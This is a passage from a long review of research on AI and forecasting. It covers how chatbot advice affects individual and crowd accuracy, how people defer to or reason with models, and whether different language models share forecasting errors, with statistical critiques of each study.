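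At $w = 0.14$ the limit is about 13, so a crowd worth ten independent people improves even if the machine's variance is about a third higher than one person's. A crowd worth a hundred improves only if the machine's variance is below 13% of a person's. If everyone copies the machine, the limit drops to 1, and the crowd improves only if the machine is more accurate than the crowd's own average. Real crowds are worth far fewer independent people than their headcount, so the volunteers' caution probably kept their crowd below the limit.

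People also gave the machine's forecast more weight when it favored the outcome they already favored, but with greater confidence. This confirmation bias was nearly twice as strong among less skilled forecasters. Skilled forecasters gave the machine more weight overall and were better at recognizing when it would help. In simulations, the bias had little effect on accuracy, and most of the harm occurred when the machine's forecasts were poor.

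The effect on calibration could be worse. A forecaster at 70% who moves readily toward a machine's forecast of 90%, but reluctantly toward one of 50%, will end up too extreme on average even if the machine is perfectly calibrated. Abeliuk and colleagues did not test for this.

### A chatbot for 991 people

Results from SAGE may not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot can explain its reasoning and respond to objections, while an ARIMA forecast is just a line on a chart. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as advisers and found that access to either of two assistants made individual forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

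They collected the forecasts on November 21, 2023, from people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. After excluding those who failed an attention check or never used their chatbot, they had 991 people in three groups:

- The superforecasting group had GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, with instructions to start from how often similar events had happened, weigh the evidence on both sides and state its uncertainty.
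- The overconfident group had the same model with instructions to ignore base rates and be too sure of itself. Schoenegger and colleagues call this the "noisy" assistant.
- The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts at all.

This team's questions all asked for a number, such as the Dow Jones Transportation Average at the end of December, rather than a probability. The error was the distance between the forecast and the truth. The team removed the top and bottom 5% of errors and divided the rest by the control group's standard deviation to make questions comparable. It had planned to trim only the control group's errors, but under that plan some groups' errors differed a thousandfold.

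The last two columns of the table show how far off the assistants were when the researchers asked them directly.

| Question | Control | Super-forecasting group | Over-confident group | Super-forecasting assistant alone | Over-confident assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
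| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Rubles per dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |
| Average error | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |

The superforecasting assistant cut the average error by 24% and the overconfident one cut it by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is strange because the overconfident assistant's own answers were worse on every question.

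The Bitcoin question explains much of it. The hash rate measures how much computing power runs the Bitcoin network. Forecasters had to give it in trillions of calculations per second, and the correct answer was in the hundreds of millions. Many people seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, which was in the tens of thousands of dollars. People with the overconfident assistant were less than half as likely as the other groups to give a number that could have been the price, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference was significant. This analysis was exploratory, because the team had not planned in advance to drop the question.

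The overconfident assistant still helped when the Bitcoin question was excluded. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most people don't know how many commercial flights are in operation, so an answer that is 46% too high is far better than a wild guess. Wild guesses also inflate the control group's standard deviation, so a miss of 46% counts as a small error. The trial can't separate these explanations, because the control group's chatbot was weaker and also gave no numbers. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how people would have done on their own.

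The assistant's overconfidence also had little chance to do harm. People submitted a single number with no probability or range, so someone who was far too sure of a number scored the same as someone who gave it tentatively. The result is good evidence that rough estimates help people who know little about a subject, but it does not show that overconfident advice is safe for people who forecast probabilities.

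Unlike in SAGE, skilled people did not benefit more than others. This is weak evidence that the experiments really differed, because the trial measured skill with only three short probability questions and guesses about other people's answers to them.

### What the chatbots did to the crowd

Schoenegger and colleagues predicted that the assistants would make the crowd less accurate by pulling everyone toward similar answers. They took each group's median on each question, averaged these across questions to get one error score per group, and resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. They did not measure similarity directly, for example by comparing the spread of forecasts or the correlation between people's errors.

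| | Control | Superforecasting group | Overconfident group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person's error, six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd's error, six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average person's error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd's error, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The overconfident group had the best crowd score across all six questions, but the worst when the Bitcoin question was excluded, with nearly twice the control group's error. The control group's six medians add up to about 3.3, and the Bitcoin question alone contributes about 2.55 of that.

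In the five-question result, the overconfident assistant cut the average person's error by 29%, yet the crowd's error rose from 0.15 to 0.28. Theory predicts this danger when forecasters share an adviser. The assistant's own answers were too high on all six questions, so its users may have shared the same upward error. The superforecasting assistant did no detectable harm to the crowd. An adviser that makes individuals more accurate can still make the crowd less accurate, although this evidence comes from five questions and an unplanned analysis.

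It is also unclear what the crowd score measures. Schoenegger and colleagues first say they used the crowd's median forecast, but later describe taking medians of the dependent variable, which in this trial was the error. The two can be very different. If the answer is 100, and half the people say 80 and half say 120, the median forecast is exactly right but the median error is 20. If they used the median error, the test measured the typical person's accuracy and missed the benefit of combining forecasts. In either case, the overconfident assistant removed many wild guesses but made the middle of the group less accurate.

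Schoenegger and colleagues say they are largely agnostic about the effect on crowd forecasts, and reject only the claim that assistants consistently make them worse. That seems right. With 991 people, the trial can estimate fairly precisely how these assistants affected answers to these six questions, but a large number of participants does little to show how they would affect answers to other questions. All six questions also resolved within the same few weeks, so the same news could have affected several of them.

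Six questions are far too few to measure shared error. If two forecasters' errors were unrelated, their correlation over six questions would still be above 0.8 or below −0.8 about one time in twenty. The trial also did not measure calibration. It could have done so by asking people for a range they were 90% sure contained the answer and checking how often it did, but a useful estimate would have needed many more questions.

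### Deferring, confirming and reasoning

People use AI in very different ways, which group averages don't show. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) examined these differences in a pilot study with 77 people in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts, and 42 of them had access to one of four language models. Each team answered ten questions from a set of 30 live contracts on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. The contracts resolved between November 2025 and January 2026.

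Ming watched how the 42 people with AI worked, then sorted them into three groups. "Automators" deferred to the model and added little reasoning of their own. "Validators" made a guess and used the model to confirm it. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the model, looking for what could make the forecast wrong while the model supplied data. The Brier scores below are on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
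|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Deferred to the model | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to confirm a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Average of the four models alone | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |

Only the nine people who reasoned with the model beat the models working alone. On average they were slightly worse than the market, with a confidence interval of 0.035 to 0.041, though Ming describes them as matching or exceeding it. The summary also describes people who deferred as matching the model, but their error was nearly twice the models' average and higher than even the weakest model's, so they can't have been copying it faithfully. The people who used AI to confirm a guess scored worse than someone who says 50% every time. A calibrated forecaster would do that only through bad luck, so they were probably confident and wrong.

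These numbers warrant a lot of caution. Nobody assigned the styles at random, and the people who reasoned with the model also scored much higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives, so they might have done well with any tool. Teammates also influence each other, so 42 people in 14 teams provide less evidence than 42 independent observations would.

The scores are also suspiciously uniform. The confidence interval for people without AI runs only from 0.144 to 0.150, which implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.009. But each team answered ten randomly drawn questions, and that random selection alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a forecaster who always says 80% or 20% and is right on 80% of the pool. Ming acknowledges the low variance and excluded one participant whose recorded Brier score was below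 zero, which is impossible. The pilot's three styles usefully describe how people use AI, but its scores are weak evidence of how well each style works.

Ming did not combine the forecasts into an aggregate, but the effect of each style is easy to work out.

Forecasters who defer to a model add copies of its forecast to the crowd. If 24 of 42 people copied the same model exactly, it would get 57% of the weight in a simple average. It would get all of the weight in a median, because a number given by more than half the crowd is always the median. Copying could still improve accuracy if the model is better than the crowd, and the pilot's models were better than its unaided individuals. But the median would then be one model's forecast, with that model's calibration, however many people submitted it.

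Using a model to confirm a forecast makes people more confident without giving them new evidence. Suppose someone at 70% asks the model for supporting arguments and moves to 84%, which doubles the log-odds of their forecast. If the platform already doubles the log-odds of its aggregate, a crowd of such people now produces a forecast of 97% instead of 84%. The platform can't rely on a drop in disagreement to reveal the problem, because disagreement may not drop. If people on the other side move from 30% to 16% in the same way, the spread between forecasts grows while the information stays the same.

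Forecasters who reason with the model are the most likely to improve an aggregate, because they can add facts the model lacked or catch its mistakes. But two people who reason with the same model still share much of its evidence. In a simple average, the nine people in the pilot who reasoned this way would get only 21% of the weight, and a platform would need a long record of resolved questions to identify them.

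It may be possible to move people from one style to another. Ming gave 30 other people a model that responded with questions instead of answers. The share who reasoned with it rose to 30%, from 21% in the main study. People who would otherwise have deferred scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Almost everyone hated the model, rating their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

### Evidence from newer models

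GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access in the 991-person trial, and its training data ended seven months before the forecasts. Today's assistants can search the news and are much more capable, so people may have better reasons to follow them. No randomized trial of similar size appears to have given forecasters a model from 2025 or 2026 and measured both the individuals and the crowd. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (August 2026), cites the 991-person trial and Ming's pilot as its evidence on forecasters who use AI.

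In a smaller experiment, reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast, saw advice and then revised. They gave a weight of 0.55 to a personal AI, the same as to a human expert, and 0.65 to an AI presented as a company's own. When they saw both AIs, they kept a weight of only 0.35 on their own first forecast. Their accuracy improved on average. The weights they gave to AI advice are about four times what SAGE's volunteers gave ARIMA, but the tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that trust in machines has grown. At $w = 0.55$, a crowd worth ten independent people improves only if the AI's noise variance is below about 26% of a person's.

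Advice can also push everyone in the same direction. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that everyone first made a private forecast for one month ahead, then either talked to colleagues or consulted ChatGPT. The people who used ChatGPT became more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. But the experiment covered only one stock over one month, and if Nvidia's price had jumped, the optimists would have looked like the better forecasters.

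*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared prediction markets on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Human-only markets were the most accurate in two of the three fields where people traded, and a mixed market of people and AI was the most accurate in the third. The AI in the mixed market was a fellow trader, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when people take its advice. Ming is preparing a larger, preregistered study that would assign people to styles of AI use where possible, to help separate the effect of the style from the effect of the kind of person who adopts it.

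## A crowd of twelve language models

A platform could combine the forecasts of several models instead of giving AI advice to human forecasters. Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, tested this with twelve models and found that their median forecast was about as accurate as a human crowd's. (Philipp Schoenegger also led the 991-person chatbot trial.) The models are long out of date, but the strength of the evidence still matters because later research on crowds of models often starts from this result.

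### Twelve models and 925 people

The questions came from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. All 31 had yes-or-no answers, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before the new year. The answers couldn't be in any model's training data, because nobody knew them yet.

The researchers asked each model for a forecast three times within 48 hours of each question opening, and told it to reason like a superforecaster. They took the median of all the answers and compared it with the human median from about the same time.

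Both crowds were effectively smaller than their nominal sizes of twelve models and 925 people. Three pairs of models were closely related, such as GPT-4 with and without web search. The 925 people each made at least one forecast at some point in the tournament, so probably far fewer contributed to each early median.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 with web search | 0.16 |
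| Bard | 0.19 |
| Human median | 0.19 |
| Median of the twelve models | 0.20 |
| Average of the twelve models' own scores | 0.23 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Coral, the weakest model | 0.38 |

The model crowd did better than its average member and significantly better than always forecasting 50% (p = 0.026). It did not beat its best member, GPT-4. GPT-4's lead was not statistically significant, but anyone choosing a single model in 2023 would probably have chosen it.

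### Why finding no difference is weak evidence

The difference between the two crowds' scores was far from significant (p = 0.85), but this doesn't show that the crowds were equally good. Brier scores vary so much from question to question that a comparison over 31 questions is imprecise. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval runs from the models being 0.07 better to being 0.09 worse. For this test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true difference would have to be about 0.11, which is nearly twice the human crowd's advantage over always saying 50%.

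Comparing the human crowd with always saying 50% in the same way gives a p-value of about 0.1. So these 31 questions can't firmly establish that the people did better than a forecaster with no information, but that doesn't mean the people had none.

Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen size. They chose 0.081, and the data ruled out anything larger. But someone who always says 50% scores only 0.06 worse than the human crowd, so even a crowd of models with no information could count as equivalent. The researchers acknowledge that these bounds are wide and that they had not planned the test in advance. In the preprint, they also thank two people for helping to find and correct a coding error.

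The published test treats the two crowds' scores as unrelated samples. Comparing the crowds question by question would have been better, since a surprising outcome worsens both scores. At the variability seen here, an unpaired test would need about 1,000 questions to reliably detect a difference of 0.02. A paired test would need about 540 if the crowds' scores had a correlation of 0.5. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses paired differences to compare models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. The 31 questions in the published test were also not fully independent, because several concerned the war in Gaza.

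### The lean towards Yes

The models' forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content.

The evidence for this lean is weaker than the article's statistics suggest. The reported test statistic of 86.2 seems to come from comparing the average of 57.35 with 0.5 instead of 50. The correct value is about 11. The test also shows only that the forecasts averaged above 50%, not that they were too high for these questions. If 57% had been the right probability for every event, there would still have been about a 12% chance that 14 or fewer of the 31 happened.

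The calibration results have a similar problem. The crowd's calibration error was 0.041, lower than that of every individual model except Falcon-180B (0.027). Schoenegger and colleagues call the crowd overconfident, meaning that events happened less often than it forecast. This is the same lean towards Yes, which is different from making forecasts that are too extreme in both directions.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 31 forecasts fell into six groups would also have a measured error of about 0.04, just by chance. The study therefore can't show whether the crowd was well calibrated. Low calibration error didn't go with accuracy either. Falcon had a low calibration error but a Brier score of 0.21, while GPT-4 had the best Brier score and a calibration error of 0.075.

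Newer models still have this problem. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026), models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ranges that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. The ranges contained it between 23% and 100% of the time, and pooling different models did not improve calibration.

### Showing a model the human median

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could make good use of a human crowd's forecast. Each model first gave a probability range for each of the 31 questions, and the midpoint counted as its forecast. The researchers then gave the model the human median, with a reminder that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong, and asked for a new range. They did this three times per question.

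GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14, and Claude 2's improved from 0.22 to 0.15. The article puts the gains at 17% to 28%. But simply averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did better, with a Brier score of 0.12. (In this comparison, the article seems to give the revised forecasts slightly different scores, 0.13 and 0.14.) The advantage of averaging was statistically significant, but the test counted three runs on the same question as independent results.

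Averaging probably did better because it keeps the two sources of information separate until the end. If $m$ is the model's first forecast, $h$ is the human median and $w$ is the weight the model gives to the median, the revised forecast is

$$r = (1-w)\,m + w\,h$$

Only the first term can contain information the crowd forecast lacks, and it shrinks as the model's forecast moves towards the crowd's. If $w$ were always one half, the revised forecast would be the simple average. In practice, the model's weight varies by question, and these varying weights performed worse than a constant one half.

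The problem grows if a platform then combines the revised forecast with the crowd's. Suppose the crowd's forecast is 40% and the model's is 80%. Their average is 60%. But if the model is first shown the crowd's forecast and revises its own to 50%, the average is 45%. The model's original forecast now has only an eighth of the weight, and the platform can't correct this without a record of that forecast.

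Schoenegger and colleagues also found that the models changed their forecasts more when their initial forecasts were further from the human median, with correlations of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. They interpret this as a sign of sensible updating, but it is weak evidence that the models updated by the right amount, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way to the median would have a perfect correlation.

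The article doesn't compare either method with the human median alone, which may have been the best forecast. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity gives the Brier score of an average of two forecasts as the mean of their scores minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between them. If GPT-4 scored 0.17 and the average scored 0.12, the human median must have scored better than 0.12 unless it typically differed from GPT-4's forecast by more than about 30 percentage points. If the median did score better, GPT-4's mistake was probably moving too little toward it. The study is good evidence that averaging beat these two models' own attempts to combine the forecasts, but not that the models improved on the human median.

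### Letting models read each other's reasoning

A human median comes without arguments, but models in a group can exchange them. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested whether this makes the models' forecasts more accurate. They used groups of three models and 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters. Some groups had one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one model. Each model made a forecast, read the other two forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then made a second forecast. The group's forecast was the median.

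The researchers also varied what the models knew. They had Gemini condense people's comments on each question into three pieces of background information. In groups with shared information, every model saw all three pieces. In groups with distributed information, each model saw a different one.

The table shows log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Before | After | Change | p-value |
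|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, shared information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models, distributed information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Same model, shared information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Same model, distributed information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Deliberation improved the score by about 4% when different models had the same information. The gain was about as large when they had different information, but it varied more between questions and was not statistically significant. Groups of identical models got slightly worse, though this could easily be due to chance.

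The one significant result is fairly fragile. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without adjusting for multiple testing, and a standard adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125. A direct comparison between the groups is more persuasive. With shared information, the change was 0.040 better for different models than for identical ones, which is about 2.5 standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. But this is only one of several comparisons someone could make after seeing the results.

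Mixing different models helped at least as much as letting them deliberate. Before any deliberation, with shared information, groups of different models scored 0.024 better than groups of identical models. With distributed information, they scored 0.042 better. Deliberation had no clear effect on calibration.

Schneider and Schramm had expected deliberation to help most when each model had information the others didn't. They couldn't really test this, because the background information did not significantly improve even the first forecasts, which left little to gain from pooling it.

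*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) reports much larger gains from dividing the evidence among the models. Its system gives each model some shared evidence and some that no other model has, then lets the models exchange their reasoning. On 375 questions from prediction markets, the system's Brier score was 12% to 18% better than the strongest alternatives' scores. Most of the benefit of deliberation disappeared when all the models had the same evidence, because they herded instead of revising their beliefs on the merits.

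The two studies are compatible if private evidence helps only when it is informative. Outside forecasting, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also found that deliberation helped panels of different AI judges, while panels of identical judges were more accurate when they voted than when they deliberated to reach a consensus. Different models may help because they make different mistakes, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that Schneider and Schramm did not measure this directly.

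### Questions whose answers the models had seen

Douven measured how similar models' mistakes were, using forecasts from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Ten were commercial models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five were small models that ran on a local computer. None could search the internet.

All the questions had already resolved, so the models' training data could have included some of the answers, a problem called contamination. To deal with it, Douven separated out 94 "clean" questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, by which time every model's training data had ended.

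The commercial models did better on questions whose answers could have been in their training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended, but for only 44% of the later ones. On the original 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than that of the commercial models. On the clean questions, it was 8.9% worse. The small models' score hardly changed (0.345 and 0.340), while the commercial models' score worsened from 0.254 to 0.312, so much of the commercial models' apparent forecasting skill was probably memory.

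The ranking of individual models also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, rose from fourteenth to sixth. Ninety-four questions are too few for a reliable ranking, so some of this movement is luck.

Douven also compared the models with Manifold's prices on the date each model's training data ended. The market did better than every model, and the models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. This comparison is misleading for the newest models because about three-quarters of the questions had resolved by that date, and the market price for those questions was the closing price. The three GPT-5 models are a fairer test, since only 27 of the 208 questions had resolved when their training data ended. They scored between 0.328 and 0.347, and the market scored 0.204.

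This doesn't contradict the twelve-model study, which used different questions and compared the models with early tournament forecasts. Manifold's traders had much longer to react to news and to each other.

### Which ways of combining the models worked

Douven tried several ways of combining the 15 forecasts. Some, such as the mean and median, need no training. He also fitted a small neural network and a logistic regression to the 160 older questions and tested them on the clean ones. Logistic regression adds up the forecasts with a fitted weight for each model and converts the total into a probability.

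| Method | Brier score on the 94 clean questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The two fitted rules beat every individual model and every untrained method. Averaging log-odds did even worse than taking the median. Only logistic regression beat a constant forecast of 50%, which is what someone with no information would give, and its margin was just 0.009.

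Most of the improvement therefore came from making the forecasts less extreme, whereas the Good Judgment Project's averages had to be made more extreme. Replacing the mean with a constant 50% would achieve about seven-eighths of logistic regression's gain. Douven also found a formula that scored 0.243 using just two models. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a probability. The formula avoids confident mistakes because it can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%.

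The fitted rules also captured some real information. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, logistic regression gave the higher probability to the right one 63% of the time. The mean did so only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Douven argues that this information came from diversity, meaning that the models made different mistakes, and not from spread, meaning how far apart their forecasts were. If one model always gives a probability ten points higher than another, their forecasts differ on every question, but both misjudge the same events. If one is bad at elections and the other is bad at share prices, their errors can offset each other even when the average spread is no larger.

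To test this, Douven measured how strongly each model's squared errors correlated with the other models' errors. Logistic regression tended to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were more distinct (rank correlation 0.48). The weights were almost unrelated to the models' individual accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

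This fits the idea that a weak model can be useful if its mistakes are unusual, but the evidence is limited. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 or stronger in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Regression weights are also unstable when the input forecasts are similar, and Aitchison and colleagues found that many leading models' forecasts are highly correlated. Some models had also seen the answers to the questions used to estimate the weights, so the weights may partly reflect which models remembered which answers.

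## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Combining forecasts from several AI models helps little if the models all miss the same questions in the same direction. People who each consult a different AI could also make the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro tested whether three models made similar forecasting errors and whether those errors had spread to the human crowd on Metaculus. All three models leaned towards Yes, but the study's best-known figure, a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, is much weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems. Spiro found no sign that the errors had spread to the Metaculus crowd, although his test could easily have missed it.

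### Three models on 568 questions

Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between January 2019 and December 2025 and had at least 20 human forecasters. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave one probability per question. They received only the question's title and background, couldn't search the internet, and were told to answer with only a number. All three are far behind current models, and today's forecasting bots usually search the news and reason before they answer.

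| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average forecast minus share of events that happened | +11.8 points | +7.1 points | +14.0 points | not given |

Spiro defined each error as the forecast minus the outcome. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

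Many of the questions predate most of the models' training data, so the models may have remembered some answers. Spiro counted a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Removing these 154 questions raised the average correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

This filter is crude because it misses a leak if only one model had memorized the answer, or if a model had memorized it but forecast 90%. It also removes easy questions that the models could have gotten right without a leak, which makes their scores on the remaining questions look worse. Douven avoided both problems by sorting questions by resolution date. Spiro's published scores also don't quite fit the filter. Each model's error on a removed question was below 5 points, so GPT-4o's Brier score on all 568 questions should be at most about 0.177, but Spiro reports 0.183.

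The clearest shared mistake is a lean towards Yes. With this many questions, the standard error of each model's average error is less than 2 points, so luck is very unlikely to explain even Claude's lean of 7 points. Averaging Spiro's three models still gives a mean that is 11 points too high. The twelve-model crowd also leaned towards Yes, but 31 questions were too few to establish that it had a real bias.

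The correlation of 0.77 doesn't measure this lean, because adding a constant to all of a forecaster's errors doesn't change the correlation. It would still be 0.77 if someone subtracted 11 points from every forecast.

### The luck that forecasters share

The correlation does include the luck of the outcome, which every forecaster shares. Let $\pi$ be the best forecast anyone could have made, and let $L$ be the variance of the luck, which is the average of $\pi(1-\pi)$ over the questions. If two forecasters' departures from $\pi$ each have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate at $\rho$, the correlation between their errors is

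$$r = \frac{L + \rho\sigma^2}{L + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the right forecast is 50% on every question and two forecasters independently miss it by 10 points, up or down at random. Their misses are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$) and have variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, while the outcomes vary around the right forecast with variance $L = 0.25$. The forecasters' errors, measured against the outcomes, therefore correlate at $L/(L + \sigma^2) = 0.25/0.26 = 0.96$.

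If both forecasters miss by only 5 points, the correlation rises to 0.99. If they miss by 10 points, as before, but on questions where the right forecast is 90%, it falls to 0.90. The correlation therefore depends on how accurate the forecasters are and how uncertain the questions are, even when the forecasters share no mistakes.

How much of the 0.77 correlation is due to luck depends on $L$. The published scores imply that the variance of a model's errors averaged about 0.162 and the covariance between two models' errors averaged about 0.125. The models' departures would correlate at 0.77 if $L$ were zero, and would be uncorrelated if $L$ were 0.125, because luck would then explain the whole correlation.

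The Metaculus crowd's forecasts allow a rough estimate. If they were the best available, $L$ would be about 0.084 and the models' departures would correlate at about 0.52. Some of that correlation would come from news that people had read and the models hadn't, rather than from the three models reasoning badly in the same way. The leaks complicate this calculation too, because a model that remembers the answer isn't exposed to luck, so 0.52 is only an illustration.

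Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, but the usual formula gives 1.2 at a correlation of 0.77 and 1.5 at 0.52.

### What averaging the three models would do

A more practical test is whether averaging the models improves their forecasts. Spiro didn't report a score for the average, but the published figures are enough to estimate one.

The difference between two models' errors equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels. The typical gap (the square root of the mean squared difference) was about 25 percentage points between GPT-4o and Claude, and about 29 between Gemini and each of the others. With gaps this size, one model could easily forecast 65% where another forecasts 40%. We would expect smaller gaps if the models acted as a single forecaster.

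The average of the three forecasts would have a Brier score of about 0.150, by Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. The models' scores average 0.175, and Claude, the best of them, scored 0.161. Averaging would beat Claude by about 7%, which is close to the improvement from probability training for people working alone in the Good Judgment Project. Some of the gain may come from questions where only one model had memorized the answer. Subtracting the shared lean of 11 points would lower the score further, to about 0.138, though a correction fitted to the same questions looks better than it will on new ones.

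So asking three models was probably worth the trouble, but it still left the forecasts much less accurate than the human crowd's.

### Are models more alike than people?

Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and says that the models' errors are three to five times more correlated. The human range comes from *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), which is about averaging numerical estimates, such as next quarter's unemployment rate. The comparison isn't fair because an estimate of unemployment can be very close to the truth, while a yes-or-no outcome is always 0 or 1, so even an excellent forecast of 60% misses by at least 40 points. The two independent forecasters in the example above, whose errors correlate at 0.96, could be people.

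The correlation between human forecasters' numerical errors can also be much higher than 0.3. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) studied how quickly average forecasts improve as more economists are included. They drew 30,000 random groups of each size from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using forecasts from 1968 to 2023. Averaging many economists' forecasts reduced the mean squared error only to about 80% of a single economist's for economic growth, and to about 60% for inflation.

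The correlation between forecasters' errors roughly equals the share of squared error that averaging can't remove. This implies correlations of about 0.8 for the economists' growth forecasts and 0.6 for their inflation forecasts, similar to the models' 0.77. Much of this correlation is also due to luck, since a recession that nobody expected makes every economist wrong. Diebold and colleagues found that five to ten economists provide most of the benefit of averaging.

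Spiro compared the models with the Metaculus crowd's combined forecast, which doesn't show how similar the individual forecasters' errors were. These figures therefore can't establish whether models are as diverse as people. Testing that would require forecasts from individual people and individual models on the same questions, made at the same time with the same information.

Forecasts of COVID-19 cases offer stronger evidence of shared error. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) compared the errors of models in a forecasting project run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Errors within a group of similar models often correlated above 0.95, but errors in different groups had much weaker or even negative correlations. All the models forecast the same outcomes, so the outcomes alone can't explain why some pairs of models had much more similar errors than others. The project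 included only a few distinct families of models. Their combined forecast improved on a simple baseline by 34%, whereas unbiased models with independent errors would have improved on it by 97%.

### Better ways to measure shared mistakes

One way to remove much of the luck is to measure each model's error against a strong forecast, such as the market price at the same moment, instead of against the outcome. If two models both forecast 70% when the market price is 40%, they share an error of 30 points whether or not the event happens. This measure is only as good as the reference forecast, and it counts a model as wrong whenever the model uses information that the market price doesn't reflect.

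Another is to measure disagreement between the models directly. Aitchison and colleagues did this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two forecasts are identical and increases as they move apart. For forecasts $p_a$ and $p_b$ with average $\bar p$, it is

$$\text{JS}(p_a,p_b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p_a\,\|\,\bar p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)$$

Here KL is how much log score we would expect to lose by forecasting $\bar p$ if the first forecast is correct. The formula doesn't include the outcome, so two models can't look alike by luck.

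Aitchison and colleagues gave newer models search results and tested them on 113 questions. GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4's differed more. This is better evidence about recent systems than Spiro's correlation, but all the models got their evidence through the same research process, which may have made their forecasts more alike.

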